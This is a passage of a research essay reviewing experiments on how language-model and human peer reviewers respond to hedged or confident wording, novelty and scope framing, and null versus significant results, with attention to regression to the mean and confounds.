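| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

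For every model, the confident versions score within about 0.1 points of these other rewrites. The hedged versions score lower, by around 0.1 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.8 for GLM. Two models scored the confident versions above the originals, but they scored the native-like versions about as high, so those gains may have come from rewriting in general.

The experiment barely tested whether confident wording helps, so this result doesn't rule it out. The originals contained 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the hedged ones. In a 6,000-word paper, that means going from 9 hedges to about 5 in the confident version and about 82 in the hedged one. The changes in boosters were more even, from 1.9 per 1,000 words in the originals to 3.2 in the confident versions and 0.7 in the hedged ones. The originals had few hedges to remove, so the hedged versions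 changed much more than the confident ones.

It is hard to say whether 13.6 is a realistic level. Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, also counted 13.6 in published biology articles, with 8.2 in electrical engineering and 14.6 across eight fields. But the two counts probably use different word lists. Either machine-learning authors hedge far less than electrical engineers did, or Macharla Vasu and colleagues' list catches fewer hedges. If their list catches fewer, their hedged papers are more heavily hedged than the biology articles.

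Counting hedges is also an imperfect way to measure how certain a text sounds. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) reports a correlation of only 0.55 between the number of hedges and the certainty of a sentence. For example, a sentence saying that more research is needed to establish causation can express strong doubt without using any hedges.

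The researchers also tried to separate the effect of hedges from that of boosters. A script used word lists to add or remove them in the finished rewrites of all 504 papers, and three models compared the edited texts with the unedited ones. Each cell below gives the percentage of papers whose score rose after the edit, then the percentage whose score fell.

| Edit | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
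|---|---|---|---|
| Remove added boosters from the confident version | 14 / 15 | 14 / 23 | 28 / 31 |
| Add hedges to the confident version | 7 / 23 | 6 / 39 | 26 / 40 |
| Add boosters to the hedged version | 7 / 21 | 12 / 23 | 22 / 37 |

Adding hedges lowered scores for all three models. Removing boosters had a clear effect only on Sonnet, which gave lower scores without them. Surprisingly, adding boosters to the hedged versions also lowered scores. One explanation is that a text full of both "appears to" and "clearly" contradicts itself.

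The inserted words may have lowered scores partly by making the prose awkward, which would weaken the whole test. A script that inserts words by rule is likely to produce some clumsy sentences, and both kinds of insertion lowered scores. The confident versions with added hedges had only 7.0 hedges per 1,000 words, about half as many as the full hedged versions, yet the drop in Sonnet's scores was about as lopsided (39% to 6%, against 40% to 6%). A moderate amount of hedging may be enough to produce the full drop, or some of the drop may come from awkward prose. Having the same script insert neutral words such as "here" or "also" would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

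The main comparison doesn't have this problem, since Opus 5 wrote both versions in full, and it also suggests that hedges have the larger effect. Li and colleagues found a similar imbalance with different rewriting and reviewing models. More cautious framing of claims and novelty lowered scores by 0.35 points on average, while more assertive framing raised them by 0.19.

### English style, paper quality and human agreement

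The reviewers were much less sensitive to how native-like the English was. The less native-like versions had no grammatical errors, but they used a narrower vocabulary, repeated stock phrases more often and varied their sentence structure less. None of the six models showed a significant overall preference, and the ratios ranged from 0.9 to 1.3. These rewrites altered more sentences than the confidence rewrites did, so the number of edits can't explain the effect of confidence.

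The test can detect a preference for native-like English. When the researchers told the reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style, GPT-5.5 preferred the more native-like version 6.8 times as often as the other, Sonnet 4.3 times and Gemini 2.2 times. The experiment can't show how models would treat papers with grammatical mistakes, which many authors make when writing in a second language.

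In a smaller test with 126 papers, the researchers combined the two styles. All six models preferred confident but less native-like papers to hedged but more native-like ones, and the preference was significant for four of them. Sonnet scored the confident paper higher in 24% of pairs and the hedged one higher in 4%.

In ratings on separate criteria, four of the six models rated the more native-like papers as clearer but left their other scores mostly unchanged, as a good reviewer should. The effect of confident wording is more worrying because it raised the ratings for soundness, significance and evidence in all six models. For Gemma, Qwen and Gemini, it did not significantly change the clarity rating, so for at least these three, difficulty following the hedged text can't fully explain the effect.

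All the models preferred confident wording both in papers that ICLR had accepted and in papers it had rejected, although Gemini's preference among rejected papers (31% to 26%) could easily be due to chance. Sonnet preferred the confident version of 44% of accepted papers and the hedged version of 6%, compared with 37% and 5% of rejected papers. The imbalance was larger among accepted papers for some models and among rejected papers for others, so there is no clear sign that strong research protects a paper from the penalty for hedging.

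Agreement with human reviewers also doesn't guarantee resistance to style. The researchers compared the three commercial models' scores for the original papers with human scores, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Sonnet scored 0.882, GPT-5.5 0.811 and Gemini 0.791. Individual human reviewers scored 0.835 against the average of their colleagues. Sonnet agreed most closely with the human reviewers, yet of the three models, confident wording affected its scores the most, by both ratio and average gap.

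Beating the human figure is weak evidence that a reviewer can tell good papers from bad, because a cautious reviewer can do well on this measure by keeping its scores near the human average. Sonnet did have some ability to tell them apart, and would rank an accepted paper above a rejected one about 71% of the time. But agreeing with humans on unaltered papers is different from scoring consistently between versions, and a conference choosing a reviewer would have to test for both.

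No human reviewers read the rewritten papers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, which found preliminary evidence that people rate the same abstract lower when its English is less native-like. People may therefore have a bias here that the models mostly lack, but how strongly they react to hedges in full papers is unknown.

### Is a hedge only style?

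The reviewers could not tell that a model had added the hedges, so they may have applied a penalty that makes sense for ordinary papers. Whether it does depends on how much authors' own hedges reveal about their results.

Hyland describes three uses of hedges. A scientist may write "X may cause Y" because the evidence supports exactly that. Hedges also protect an author's reputation in case a claim turns out to be wrong, and they show politeness towards readers, who will decide for themselves whether to accept the claim. A hedge that states the limits of the evidence is part of the scientific content. A self-protective hedge is also informative, because authors have more reason to protect themselves when they doubt a result. A polite hedge gives the reviewer no information about the research. Hyland adds that a hedge often can't be traced to a single motive, so a reader can't simply pick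 out the informative ones.

Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, separates how well the evidence supports a claim from how strongly the authors word it and how widely other researchers accept it. Authors need to judge the evidence before they can choose suitable wording, which is a reason to expect the wording to reflect the evidence. But Thelwall's results show that wording also depends on other things. A language model rated how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result, and in six of the journals it rated the discussion section lower than the abstract. The evidence is the same in both sections, so the difference has to come from convention, salesmanship or the space available for qualifications.

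The best evidence that wording predicts reliability comes from psychology and economics. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* (Herzenstein, Rosario et al., 2024) analyzed 299 studies that other researchers had tried to repeat, 42% of them successfully. Its first model used facts such as sample size, p-value, effect size and topic to predict which studies would replicate. Given one study that replicated and one that didn't, the model ranked the one that replicated higher about 70% of the time. Adding the text of the study raised that to about 72%. The improvement is small and was absent in roughly 30% of the random splits of the data, but it suggests that readers can learn something from wording that they can't learn from the reported statistics.

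Words from a "certainty" list were more common in studies that replicated. Words from a "future tense" list, which includes "may" and "might", were more common in studies that failed to replicate, although this association was weak (p < 0.1). This fits the idea that authors sense how solid their results are and reveal it in their writing.

This is weak evidence for penalising hedges, though. The most frequent "certainty" words in these studies were "all", "positive", "completed", "total" and "accuracy", which are hardly boosters. The "future tense" list also contains "will" and "predicted". Positive words such as "strong" and "important" were more common in studies that failed to replicate, so a reviewer that favoured all confident writing would sometimes favour the wrong papers. In abstracts, wording added essentially no information beyond the other facts. Nobody has shown that any of these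 patterns hold for machine-learning papers.

The separate ratings for evidence and significance also help test whether the models use hedges sensibly. If a reviewer reads a hedge as weakening a claim, its evidence rating should rise or stay the same, because the same experiments support a weaker claim more easily. Its significance rating might fall. All six models instead gave the hedged version lower ratings for both. That pattern makes sense only if the reviewer treats hedges as a sign that the authors privately doubt their experiments, or if it simply favors confident prose. The data can't distinguish these explanations.

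The placement of hedges could help show whether a reviewer uses them as information or dislikes them in general. Authors with a specific worry tend to hedge the result they are worried about. Opus 5 had a general instruction to hedge, and in the researchers' own paper it added "appears" to the statement that Sonnet showed the most drastic effect, although the numbers beside it showed that this was true. A good reader would give almost no weight to that hedge. An experiment could put the same number of hedges either on a paper's weakest claims or on facts that its tables already establish. A reviewer that uses hedges as information should react more to the first version, while one that dislikes them in general should react about equally to both.

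Some response to hedges in ordinary papers is therefore defensible, but a penalty of 0.4 points in Sonnet or 0.8 in GLM looks too large for such a weak signal. The penalty may also destroy the signal, because authors who learn that models give lower scores for honest doubts can remove every "may" in a few minutes. Human readers would then have less information about those doubts.

### Uncertain answers in 2024

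An earlier paper, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), introduced EMBER, a set of tests of how hedged and confident wording affects language models that judge short answers. In the main test, the judge saw a factual question and a reference answer, and decided whether another model's answer was correct. GPT-4o added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that" to the other model's answers, and people checked that the results sounded natural. These phrases should not have affected the judge's decision, since it already had the right answer.

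They still influenced most of the five judges. This table shows how often each judge accepted correct answers from GPT-4.

| Judge | No added phrase | Confident phrase | Uncertain phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

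The uncertain phrases also led most judges to reject more wrong answers. Llama 3 8B, for instance, rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong answers without an added phrase and 87.2% with an uncertain one. The model had become more likely to reject any answer that sounded unsure, so its judgement had not improved. Confident phrases did not help correct answers, and with four of the five judges they slightly hurt them.

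In another EMBER test, judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to an instruction. When only the right answer contained an uncertain phrase, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Llama 3 70B then compared ordinary answers from GPT-4o with those from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after uncertain phrases were added to them.

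People did much better. Three annotators judged 100 answers in each condition of the factual test, and their accuracy was 87.3% without added phrases, 87.3% with confident ones and 87.0% with uncertain ones. The group was small and had the reference answers, so this is weak evidence of how experts would treat a hedged research paper. But it shows that the task did not require penalizing uncertainty.

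The EMBER paper concluded that larger models were more robust. The two Llama models fit that trend well, and the GPT-4 models were the steadiest when choosing between two answers. But the trend was already uneven in 2024. On the correct answers in the table, GPT-4o was far more sensitive to uncertain phrases than the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The 2026 results show no clear trend with size or ability. Among the open models, the preference ratio falls from 6.0 for Gemma to 3.7 for Qwen and 2.9 for GLM as the models get larger, but GLM has the biggest average gap in points. Of the commercial models, GPT-5.5 has a small gap, while Sonnet 4.6 has a larger gap and the highest ratio of all six models. The two studies used different models and very different tasks, so they can't show whether models have become more or less sensitive to hedges since 2024. A judge with a reference answer can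 ignore tone and check the facts, but a reviewer of a new paper has no reference answer, so even a much more capable model may rely on how confident the authors sound when it can't verify the result.

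## Which rhetorical choices move the score

Besides deciding how much to hedge, authors decide how new to call their method, how widely to say it applies, and how much to stress that it beat competing methods. In August 2026, Li and colleagues published an experiment that varied six such choices separately. For three of them, the scores of opposite versions of the same paper differed by about half a point on a ten-point scale, while the other three had little effect.

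### Six choices, each pushed two ways

The researchers took 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six bands of average human rating. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper 12 times, once in a "positive" and once in a "negative" direction for each of the six rhetorical choices, which gave 2,880 rewritten papers. Each rewrite started from the original paper.

The examples below come from an imaginary paper on labelling plant photographs. Its method gets 84.1% of labels right across three collections, and the best earlier method gets 82.6%.

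| Choice | Positive version | Negative version |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing (how much the text stresses favourable comparisons) | "Our method reaches 84.1%, ahead of the best earlier method at 82.6%." | "Our method reaches 84.1%. The earlier method reaches 82.6%." |
| Novelty stance (how assertively the authors present their claims and what is new) | "We introduce a new way to train image classifiers." | "We explore a possible variation on existing training methods." |
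| Scope framing (how widely the findings apply) | "The method improves the labelling of plant photographs." | "The method improves labelling on the three collections we tested." |
| Contribution salience (how visibly the text lists its contributions) | "We make two contributions: a training method and a new collection of photographs." | "We train the classifier with our method and test it partly on photographs that we collected." |
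| Technical register (how formal the technical language is) | "We minimise the cross-entropy loss over the training set." | "We train the classifier to give the correct labels a high probability." |
| Linguistic complexity (how elaborate the vocabulary and sentences are) | "Notwithstanding its simplicity, the method yields appreciable gains." | "The method is simple, but it gives useful gains." |

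"Positive" refers only to the direction of the change, and the positive version isn't always better. In the scope example, the negative version is more exact.

Five models reviewed the papers: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They had no web search and were not told which version they were reading. Each model reviewed each version once under a standard prompt and once under a stricter one. The total, including reviews of the originals and of papers that combined several changes, was 42,396 reviews.

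The models used only a few points of the scale, giving nearly every original a 3, 5, 6 or 8. An average change of 0.3 points therefore comes from some scores jumping by one or more points rather than from every score moving slightly.

### Emphasis, novelty and scope

The averages below cover both rewriting models, both prompts and all five reviewers.

| Choice | Positive version against original | Negative version against original | Gap between the two versions | Papers whose positive version scored higher / lower |
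|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | +0.289 | −0.303 | 0.593 | 116 / 3 |
| Novelty stance | +0.187 | −0.353 | 0.538 | 117 / 2 |
| Scope framing | +0.136 | −0.289 | 0.425 | 113 / 5 |
| Contribution salience | +0.192 | +0.049 | 0.142 | 79 / 37 |
| Technical register | +0.142 | +0.034 | 0.108 | 73 / 40 |
| Linguistic complexity | +0.017 | +0.006 | 0.011 | 62 / 51 |

The gap between opposite versions is the most useful column because it excludes the effect of rewriting itself. The gap is almost four times as large for novelty claims as for contribution salience, although claiming novelty more assertively (+0.187) and listing contributions prominently (+0.192) raised scores by similar amounts over the originals. Papers also gained slightly when the rewriter worked the contributions into the narrative instead of listing them, which narrows the gap for contribution salience.

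The last column shows that the three large effects don't come from just a few unusual papers. But it makes the models look more consistent than they are, because each paper's result averages 20 pairs of reviews. In a single pair, noise would often reverse the order. The result for linguistic complexity, 62 wins to 51, could easily be due to chance. The effects of contribution salience and technical register are small but probably real.

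Telling a reward from a penalty still requires comparing the rewrites with the originals. Rewrites that changed only vocabulary and sentence structure left the average score across all five reviewers almost unchanged in both directions, so rewriting alone seems to have had little effect on average. If so, about two-thirds of the gap for novelty and for scope is a penalty for caution, similar to the penalty for hedging that Macharla Vasu and colleagues found. The gap for evidence framing is split about evenly between reward and penalty.

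The order of the top three choices is less certain than it looks in the table because it changes with the model that did the rewriting. When reviewers used the standard prompt, evidence framing had the third-largest gap with GPT-5.5 as the rewriter (0.30, against 0.39 for novelty and 0.36 for scope) but the largest with Opus 4.8 (0.63). Opus may have followed the instruction more vigorously. The design doesn't ensure that the six changes are equally strong, so a small gap could mean either that a choice has little effect on reviewers or that the rewriters didn't change it much.

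The effects also overlap. With Opus as the rewriter, the average gains from the six positive changes add up to 1.28 points, but asking for all six at once raised scores by only 0.38. With GPT-5.5, the separate gains add up to 0.64, but the combined rewrite raised scores by only 0.03. A paper that makes bolder claims about novelty probably also stresses its favourable comparisons.

A half-point gap matters most near the line between acceptance and rejection. The share of reviews with a score of 6 or more was 13 percentage points higher with positive evidence framing than with negative. The difference was 12 points for novelty framing and 9 for scope framing.

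### Which of these reactions are reasonable?

The effect of scope is the easiest to justify. A paper that claims to improve labelling on three collections of plant photographs claims less than one that claims to improve it for plant photographs in general, so a reviewer may fairly see a smaller contribution. The separate ratings under the standard prompt fit this reading. Narrower scope lowered the contribution rating by 0.16 points, on a scale where papers averaged about 3, and left soundness unchanged. It would be better still if reviewers asked whether the evidence supported the broader claim, since both versions of each paper had the same evidence.

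The effect of novelty claims is harder to defend. To judge how new a method is, a reviewer has to know the earlier literature, and these models had only their memory and the paper itself. As with hedges, the authors' modesty may be informative, which could justify a lower rating for contribution, which fell by 0.14. But it doesn't explain why soundness also fell, by 0.10, since modesty about a method's originality doesn't make the method less sound.

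The reaction to evidence framing is the hardest to justify, because the reviewer can compare the results without the authors' opinion of them. If a paper reports 84.1% and 82.6%, anyone can see which is higher. Yet playing down such comparisons lowered the contribution score by 0.15 and the soundness score by 0.07, while the presentation score rose slightly. The models seem to have relied partly on the prose to judge how good the results were. Spun abstracts exploit the same weakness by putting a flattering number first, although here the rewriters were supposed to keep all the numbers.

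A human reviewer short on time might do the same. Li and colleagues did not give the rewritten papers to people, so their experiment can't show whether the models are worse than human reviewers.

### Reviewers that mark down every kind of rewrite

The five reviewers agreed on which direction of rewrite they preferred but not on whether a rewrite improved the paper. This table shows their responses to changes in novelty stance under the standard prompt, averaged over the two rewriting models. The last column averages all 12 kinds of rewrite.

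| Reviewer | More assertive | More cautious | Gap | All 12 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.36 | 0.47 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +0.25 | −0.40 | 0.65 | +0.11 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.33 | −0.38 | 0.71 | +0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.08 | −0.08 | 0.16 | +0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.11 | −0.48 | 0.37 | −0.22 |

Sonnet 5 scored both the assertive and the cautious versions below the originals, but it scored the assertive versions 0.37 points higher than the cautious ones. It gave lower scores after almost any rewriting, so comparing only the assertive versions with the originals would wrongly suggest that it penalizes bold claims in particular.

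It isn't clear why Sonnet 5 scored rewritten papers below the originals. Sonnet 4.6 did the same in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment, where lost references to appendices were a possible cause. That doesn't explain the result well here, because an automatic check protected the papers' cross-references. Sonnet 5 may penalize small inconsistencies introduced by rewriting, or it may favor the human authors' style. It deducted more from GPT-5.5's rewrites (about 0.27 points) than from those of Opus (0.17), another Anthropic model. Sonnet 5 may favor prose from its own model family, but GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern as a reviewer, giving larger gains to Opus's positive rewrites than to its own.

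Polishing a paper for one reviewer model could easily hurt its score with another. When GPT-5.5 rewrote papers to put more emphasis on favourable comparisons, the share that it scored at 6 or above rose from 50% to 61%. For the same rewrites, Sonnet's share fell from about 43% to about 27%.

GPT-5.5 had the smallest gap here and also the smallest gap between confident and hedged papers in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment. Its decisions were not especially steady, though. Its average score was 5.38, close to the threshold of 6. When Opus stressed the favourable comparisons, GPT-5.5's average rose by only 0.22, but the share of papers it scored at 6 or above rose from 50% to 70%.

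Gemini has the opposite problem. Under the standard prompt, it gave 104 of the 120 originals an 8, and 98% of the originals scored at least 6. Its decisions therefore hardly changed, like Gemma's in the hedging experiment.

### A stricter prompt

The strict prompt required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. It lowered the average score for rewritten papers from 6.30 to 4.93, and the share of originals scoring at least 6 from 74% to about 32%.

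Li and colleagues conclude that the strict prompt had no consistent effect on the reviewers' sensitivity to presentation. They base this partly on the average effect of all 12 kinds of rewrite, which stayed near zero under both prompts. But gains from positive rewrites cancel losses from negative ones in that average, so it can't show whether sensitivity changed. The score gaps between opposite versions are more informative.

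| Choice | Gap, standard prompt | Gap, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Novelty stance | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Scope framing | 0.42 | 0.43 |

None of the three gaps shrank under the strict prompt, and the one for evidence framing grew by more than half. Most of the growth seems to come from Gemini. Among GPT-5.5's rewrites, Gemini's gap for evidence framing rose from 0.30 to 1.11 points, while the average gap for the other four reviewers rose only from about 0.30 to 0.37. Gemini had been giving nearly every paper an 8, which left little room for framing to affect its scores, so the strict prompt may have revealed a sensitivity that was already there.

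This instruction to ignore presentation was therefore not enough, though others might work better. The result also shows that it is risky to test a reviewer only under the prompt that makes it look stable.

### Low scores rise and high scores fall

Whether a rewrite raised or lowered a score depended heavily on the original score. When a model had given the original a very low score, nearly every rewrite scored higher, including the negative ones. When it had given the original a high score, nearly every rewrite scored lower. This could mean that rewriting helps weak papers and hurts strong ones, but it could also be regression to the mean.

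Any single score contains some luck. A paper that receives a 3 is more likely than average to have been unlucky, and a second review of the same unchanged text will tend to be kinder. A paper that receives an 8 is more likely to have been lucky, and will tend to lose points. This is regression to the mean. If *r* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between papers, and the rest is noise, the expected second score is:

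second score = average + *r* × (first score − average)

Suppose the average score is 6.3 and *r* is 0.7. If papers are scored again without any changes, those that first scored 3 will average about 4.0, and those that first scored 8 will average about 7.5.

Reviewers showed no preference between elaborate and simple language, and the average effect of the two was close to zero. The rewrites that changed only linguistic complexity are therefore close to a placebo, and they provide a baseline for estimating how much of the pattern in the other rewrites reflects their specific changes. The table gives average changes under the standard prompt, and its last column combines the results for elaborate and simple language.

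| Reviewer's score for the original | Comparisons stressed | Comparisons played down | Language more elaborate or simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | +1.05 | +0.78 | +0.77 |
| 4 to 5 | +0.21 | −0.17 | +0.05 |
| 6 to 7 | +0.41 | −0.11 | +0.18 |
| 8 to 10 | −0.19 | −0.67 | −0.30 |

From the lowest band to the highest, the effect of stressing comparisons falls by 1.24 points, and the effect of changing only the language falls by 1.06. The language-only fall is 86% as large as the fall for stressing comparisons and 74% as large as the fall for playing them down, so regression to the mean could explain roughly three-quarters or more of the dependence on the starting score. After we subtract the language-only effect (last column), stressing comparisons adds between 0.1 and 0.3 points in every band, with no sign that it raises the scores of weak papers and lowers those of strong ones.

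This is an upper estimate, because the linguistic rewrites are not a perfect placebo. Any rewriting might help papers that were hard for a model to process, and that improvement would also appear in the last column. The limits of the scale also contribute, since a paper with the lowest possible score can only move up. Scoring the unchanged originals again with each model, and sorting the papers by their first score, would measure the regression directly.

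Raw score changes can be misleading, as Qwen's reviews of two papers show. Qwen gave the originals an average score of 2, and all 12 kinds of rewrite by GPT-5.5 raised that average by at least 2 points. Claiming novelty more cautiously raised it by 4.5 points, more than claiming it assertively did. It is unlikely that the same two papers needed both bolder and more modest claims. If the original scores were low partly by chance, that would explain all 12 gains.

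Sorting the papers by human rating supports the same explanation. Regression to the mean appears when researchers sort papers by the same noisy score later used to measure change. Human ratings don't share the random error in a particular model score, so sorting by them should remove most of the effect. Li and colleagues found no consistent rise or fall in the effects of rewriting across human-rating bands. This test isn't conclusive either, because the human and model scores agreed only moderately, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62.

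Chance variation in the original's score may also explain why the reviewers disagreed about which papers benefited. Their rankings of the papers were fairly similar, but their score changes were almost uncorrelated. Even the same model's changes under the two prompts had an average correlation of only 0.08. If a model happens to score an original too low, all 12 rewrites of that paper will seem to help, and other models will happen to score different originals too low.

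This doesn't affect the gaps between opposite versions, because both come from the same original and any luck in its score cancels out. But it is a problem for simpler studies that rewrite papers a model has rejected and report that their scores went up, since the scores would probably have gone up anyway.

### Was the content really the same?

The experiment can show how rhetoric alone affects a reviewer only if the rewrites preserved the science. The rewriters could change captions, tables, organisation and the interpretation of results throughout a paper. Their instructions required them to keep the methods, the reported values and comparisons, the findings and the limits of the evidence, but not the exact meaning of each sentence.

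An automatic check then compared the citations, cross-references, links, image files, mathematical environments, algorithms and bibliography of each rewritten paper with those of the original. The rewriting model had to repair any problems the check found, and the researchers discarded papers that it could not repair. The check protects well against missing equations and broken references, but it gives almost no protection against sentences that claim too much. The experiment relied on the rewriting models to follow their instructions to prevent those.

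In the plant example, suppose the new method is clearly better on two collections and about equal on the third. A rewriter stressing the comparisons might write that it "consistently outperforms" the earlier method. The paper would keep every number and citation, so it would pass the check despite the new overclaim. A rewriter playing down the comparisons might remove the sentence that explains why the comparison is fair, leaving the reader with less information about the evidence.

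If the positive versions overclaim, their higher scores would be harder to excuse, but if the negative versions lost explanations, some of their lower scores would be justified. The 0.59 gap for evidence framing could include some of both. Such slips seem most likely in evidence framing, because the rewriter has to change how the paper discusses its results. Changing linguistic complexity doesn't require this, and it had almost no effect on scores.

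Macharla Vasu and colleagues controlled the content more tightly, but they concentrated on expressions of certainty. Both experiments found a penalty for caution, which makes it less likely that altered content explains all of that effect in either one. No such second experiment exists for evidence framing. Readers who did not know the purpose of the study could compare the claims in a sample of opposite versions, and the gap in the reviewers' scores could then be measured again using only the pairs judged to make the same claims.

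Rewriting aimed at pleasing the reviewer also raised scores in the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, where some of the rewrites added unsupported interpretations.

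## Null against significant outcomes

Unlike the experiments on wording, which changed only how the text described a study's results, a result swap changes the results themselves. All the reviewers receive the same research question and methods, but some read that the treatment had a significant effect and others read that it did not. If the two groups rate the methods differently, the result must have influenced them.

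### Human reviewers

For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a short invented paper to 75 referees of a behaviourist psychology journal, and 67 replied. The paper asked whether children who win prizes for solving puzzles lose interest once the prizes stop. Most behaviourists denied that they do. For some referees, Mahoney reversed the finding by swapping the data for two groups of children. Other referees received a version without results, or one with mixed results and a discussion that leaned one way or the other. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

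| Version | Methods | Contribution | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result supports behaviourists | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Result contradicts behaviourists | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Mixed results, supportive discussion | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Mixed results, critical discussion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The referees rated identical methods 1.8 points lower when the results contradicted their school of thought. On contribution and the final recommendation, the version without results scored about as well as the version whose results supported their school, so most of the difference looks like a penalty for unwelcome results. The slant of the discussion made no clear difference.

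Mahoney got an extra test by accident, because a typing error in the paper divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 referees who read the welcome result pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who read the unwelcome one. The unwelcome result was an effect in the opposite direction, not a null result, so the experiment shows that referees favoured results that matched their beliefs, which isn't quite the same as favouring significant results.

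Atkinson, Furlong and Wampold (1982) asked 101 consulting editors at two psychology journals to evaluate a manuscript whose result was significant, nearly significant or clearly non-significant. The editors were more than three times as likely to recommend rejection when the result missed significance, even narrowly. Their ratings of the research design also varied with the result.

In the most realistic test, Emerson and colleagues (2010) submitted an invented randomised trial to two orthopaedic journals, and 210 of 238 reviewers returned reviews. Of those who read that the treatment made a difference, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read that it made none. The methods sections were identical, but reviewers gave them an average score of 8.24 when the paper reported a difference and 7.53 when it reported none.

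Science News' *Journal bias* reports that the researchers planted five errors in each manuscript. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the null version, where the treatment had failed. This is the hardest of the findings to excuse, because although a reviewer might reasonably find a null result less interesting, that doesn't justify overlooking mistakes in a positive paper.

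Elson, Huff and Utz (2020) found a smaller effect at a psychology conference they had organised. According to Neuroskeptic's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, they added an invented abstract to the real submissions, and 127 reviewers scored it. The version with a significant result scored roughly 1 point higher out of 10 (p = 0.039), a difference the organisers thought too small to affect many acceptances. The abstracts had at most 300 words, so reviewers had little besides the result to judge. On the other hand, this division of psychology was unusually committed to open science, and its members may have been more favourable to null results than most.

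The largest of these experiments used descriptions of studies instead of manuscripts. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) showed 480 economists four short descriptions each. One concerned a trial that gave $8,000 to students from low-income families. In one version the money raised the share who completed a degree by 6.6 percentage points, and in the other by 1.1 points. Both versions had the same number of students and the same standard error (2.9 points).

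The economists thought that studies with null results were 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published, which implies a fall from about 57% to 43%. This is a forecast of what journals would do, but the economists themselves also rated the quality of these studies 0.37 standard deviations lower. Journal editors penalized null results about as much as PhD students did. Only 3.4% of the invited economists took part, so the sample may not be typical.

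In a second experiment, 95 graduate students and early-career researchers rated the precision of the null results 1.27 standard deviations lower, although the standard errors were the same. Chopra and colleagues see this as a sign of faulty statistical reasoning. Some participants may instead have judged precision relative to the size of the effect. A standard error of 2.9 is less than half of an effect of 6.6 but more than twice an effect of 1.1.

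Records of real decisions are less clear. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed manuscripts submitted to journals. After adjustment for study quality and other characteristics, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.96. The difference was not significant, but the interval is wide enough to be compatible with both no bias and nearly double the odds.

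### When a lower score is fair

A null result can deserve a lower score if it leaves the question open. In the student aid example, the 95% interval for the null version runs from about −4.6 to 6.8 percentage points. This range includes the 6.6-point benefit reported in the other version, so a policymaker would learn little from it. The interval for the significant version runs from 0.9 to 12.3, which leaves the size of the benefit very uncertain but makes it doubtful that the money had no effect. An economist could fairly call the significant result more informative, so some of the penalty on importance may be reasonable.

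The weight a null result deserves depends on how its interval compares with the smallest effect worth having. In the knee trial from the opening section, the interval ran from 2 points worse to 8 points better. If patients only benefit from improvements of 10 points or more, the trial fairly clearly rules out a worthwhile benefit, and the null result deserves full credit. If 5 points would be worthwhile, the trial is inconclusive.

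A complaint about low statistical power is different because it concerns the study's design. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size, and it depends on the number of participants, not on the result. A reviewer who thinks 200 patients were too few should say so about both versions of a result swap, because raising the complaint only against the null version is bias.

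Low power is also a reason to distrust significant results. The knee trial could reach significance only if the measured difference was at least about 5 points. If the true benefit were exactly 5 points, the trial would miss it about half the time. When it did find a significant benefit, the estimate would be at least 5 points and usually higher. A good reviewer would therefore accept that the significant version had found a benefit but suspect that the estimate was too large.

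### Language models

No published experiment appears to have tested language-model reviewers with a proper result swap. The spun cancer abstracts don't provide such a test because every trial they report had a null primary outcome.

One pair of abstracts in *ReviewerGPT?* (Liu and Shah, 2023) comes close to testing a null result against a significant one. The abstracts describe two invented studies of whether coffee makes people walk faster. One had 342 participants and found no significant effect (p = 0.05001), and the other had 212 participants and found a significant one (p = 0.04999). Liu and Shah asked GPT-4 which abstract a conference should accept, based only on which had the stronger results. GPT-4 chose the smaller, significant study in all three of its responses.

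The two p-values are practically the same, so the studies provide equally strong evidence against coffee having no effect, and the larger study measures the effect more precisely. In the response Liu and Shah print, GPT-4 wrote that the p-values were very close and that the larger study should have more power, but it still chose the smaller study because its result was significant.

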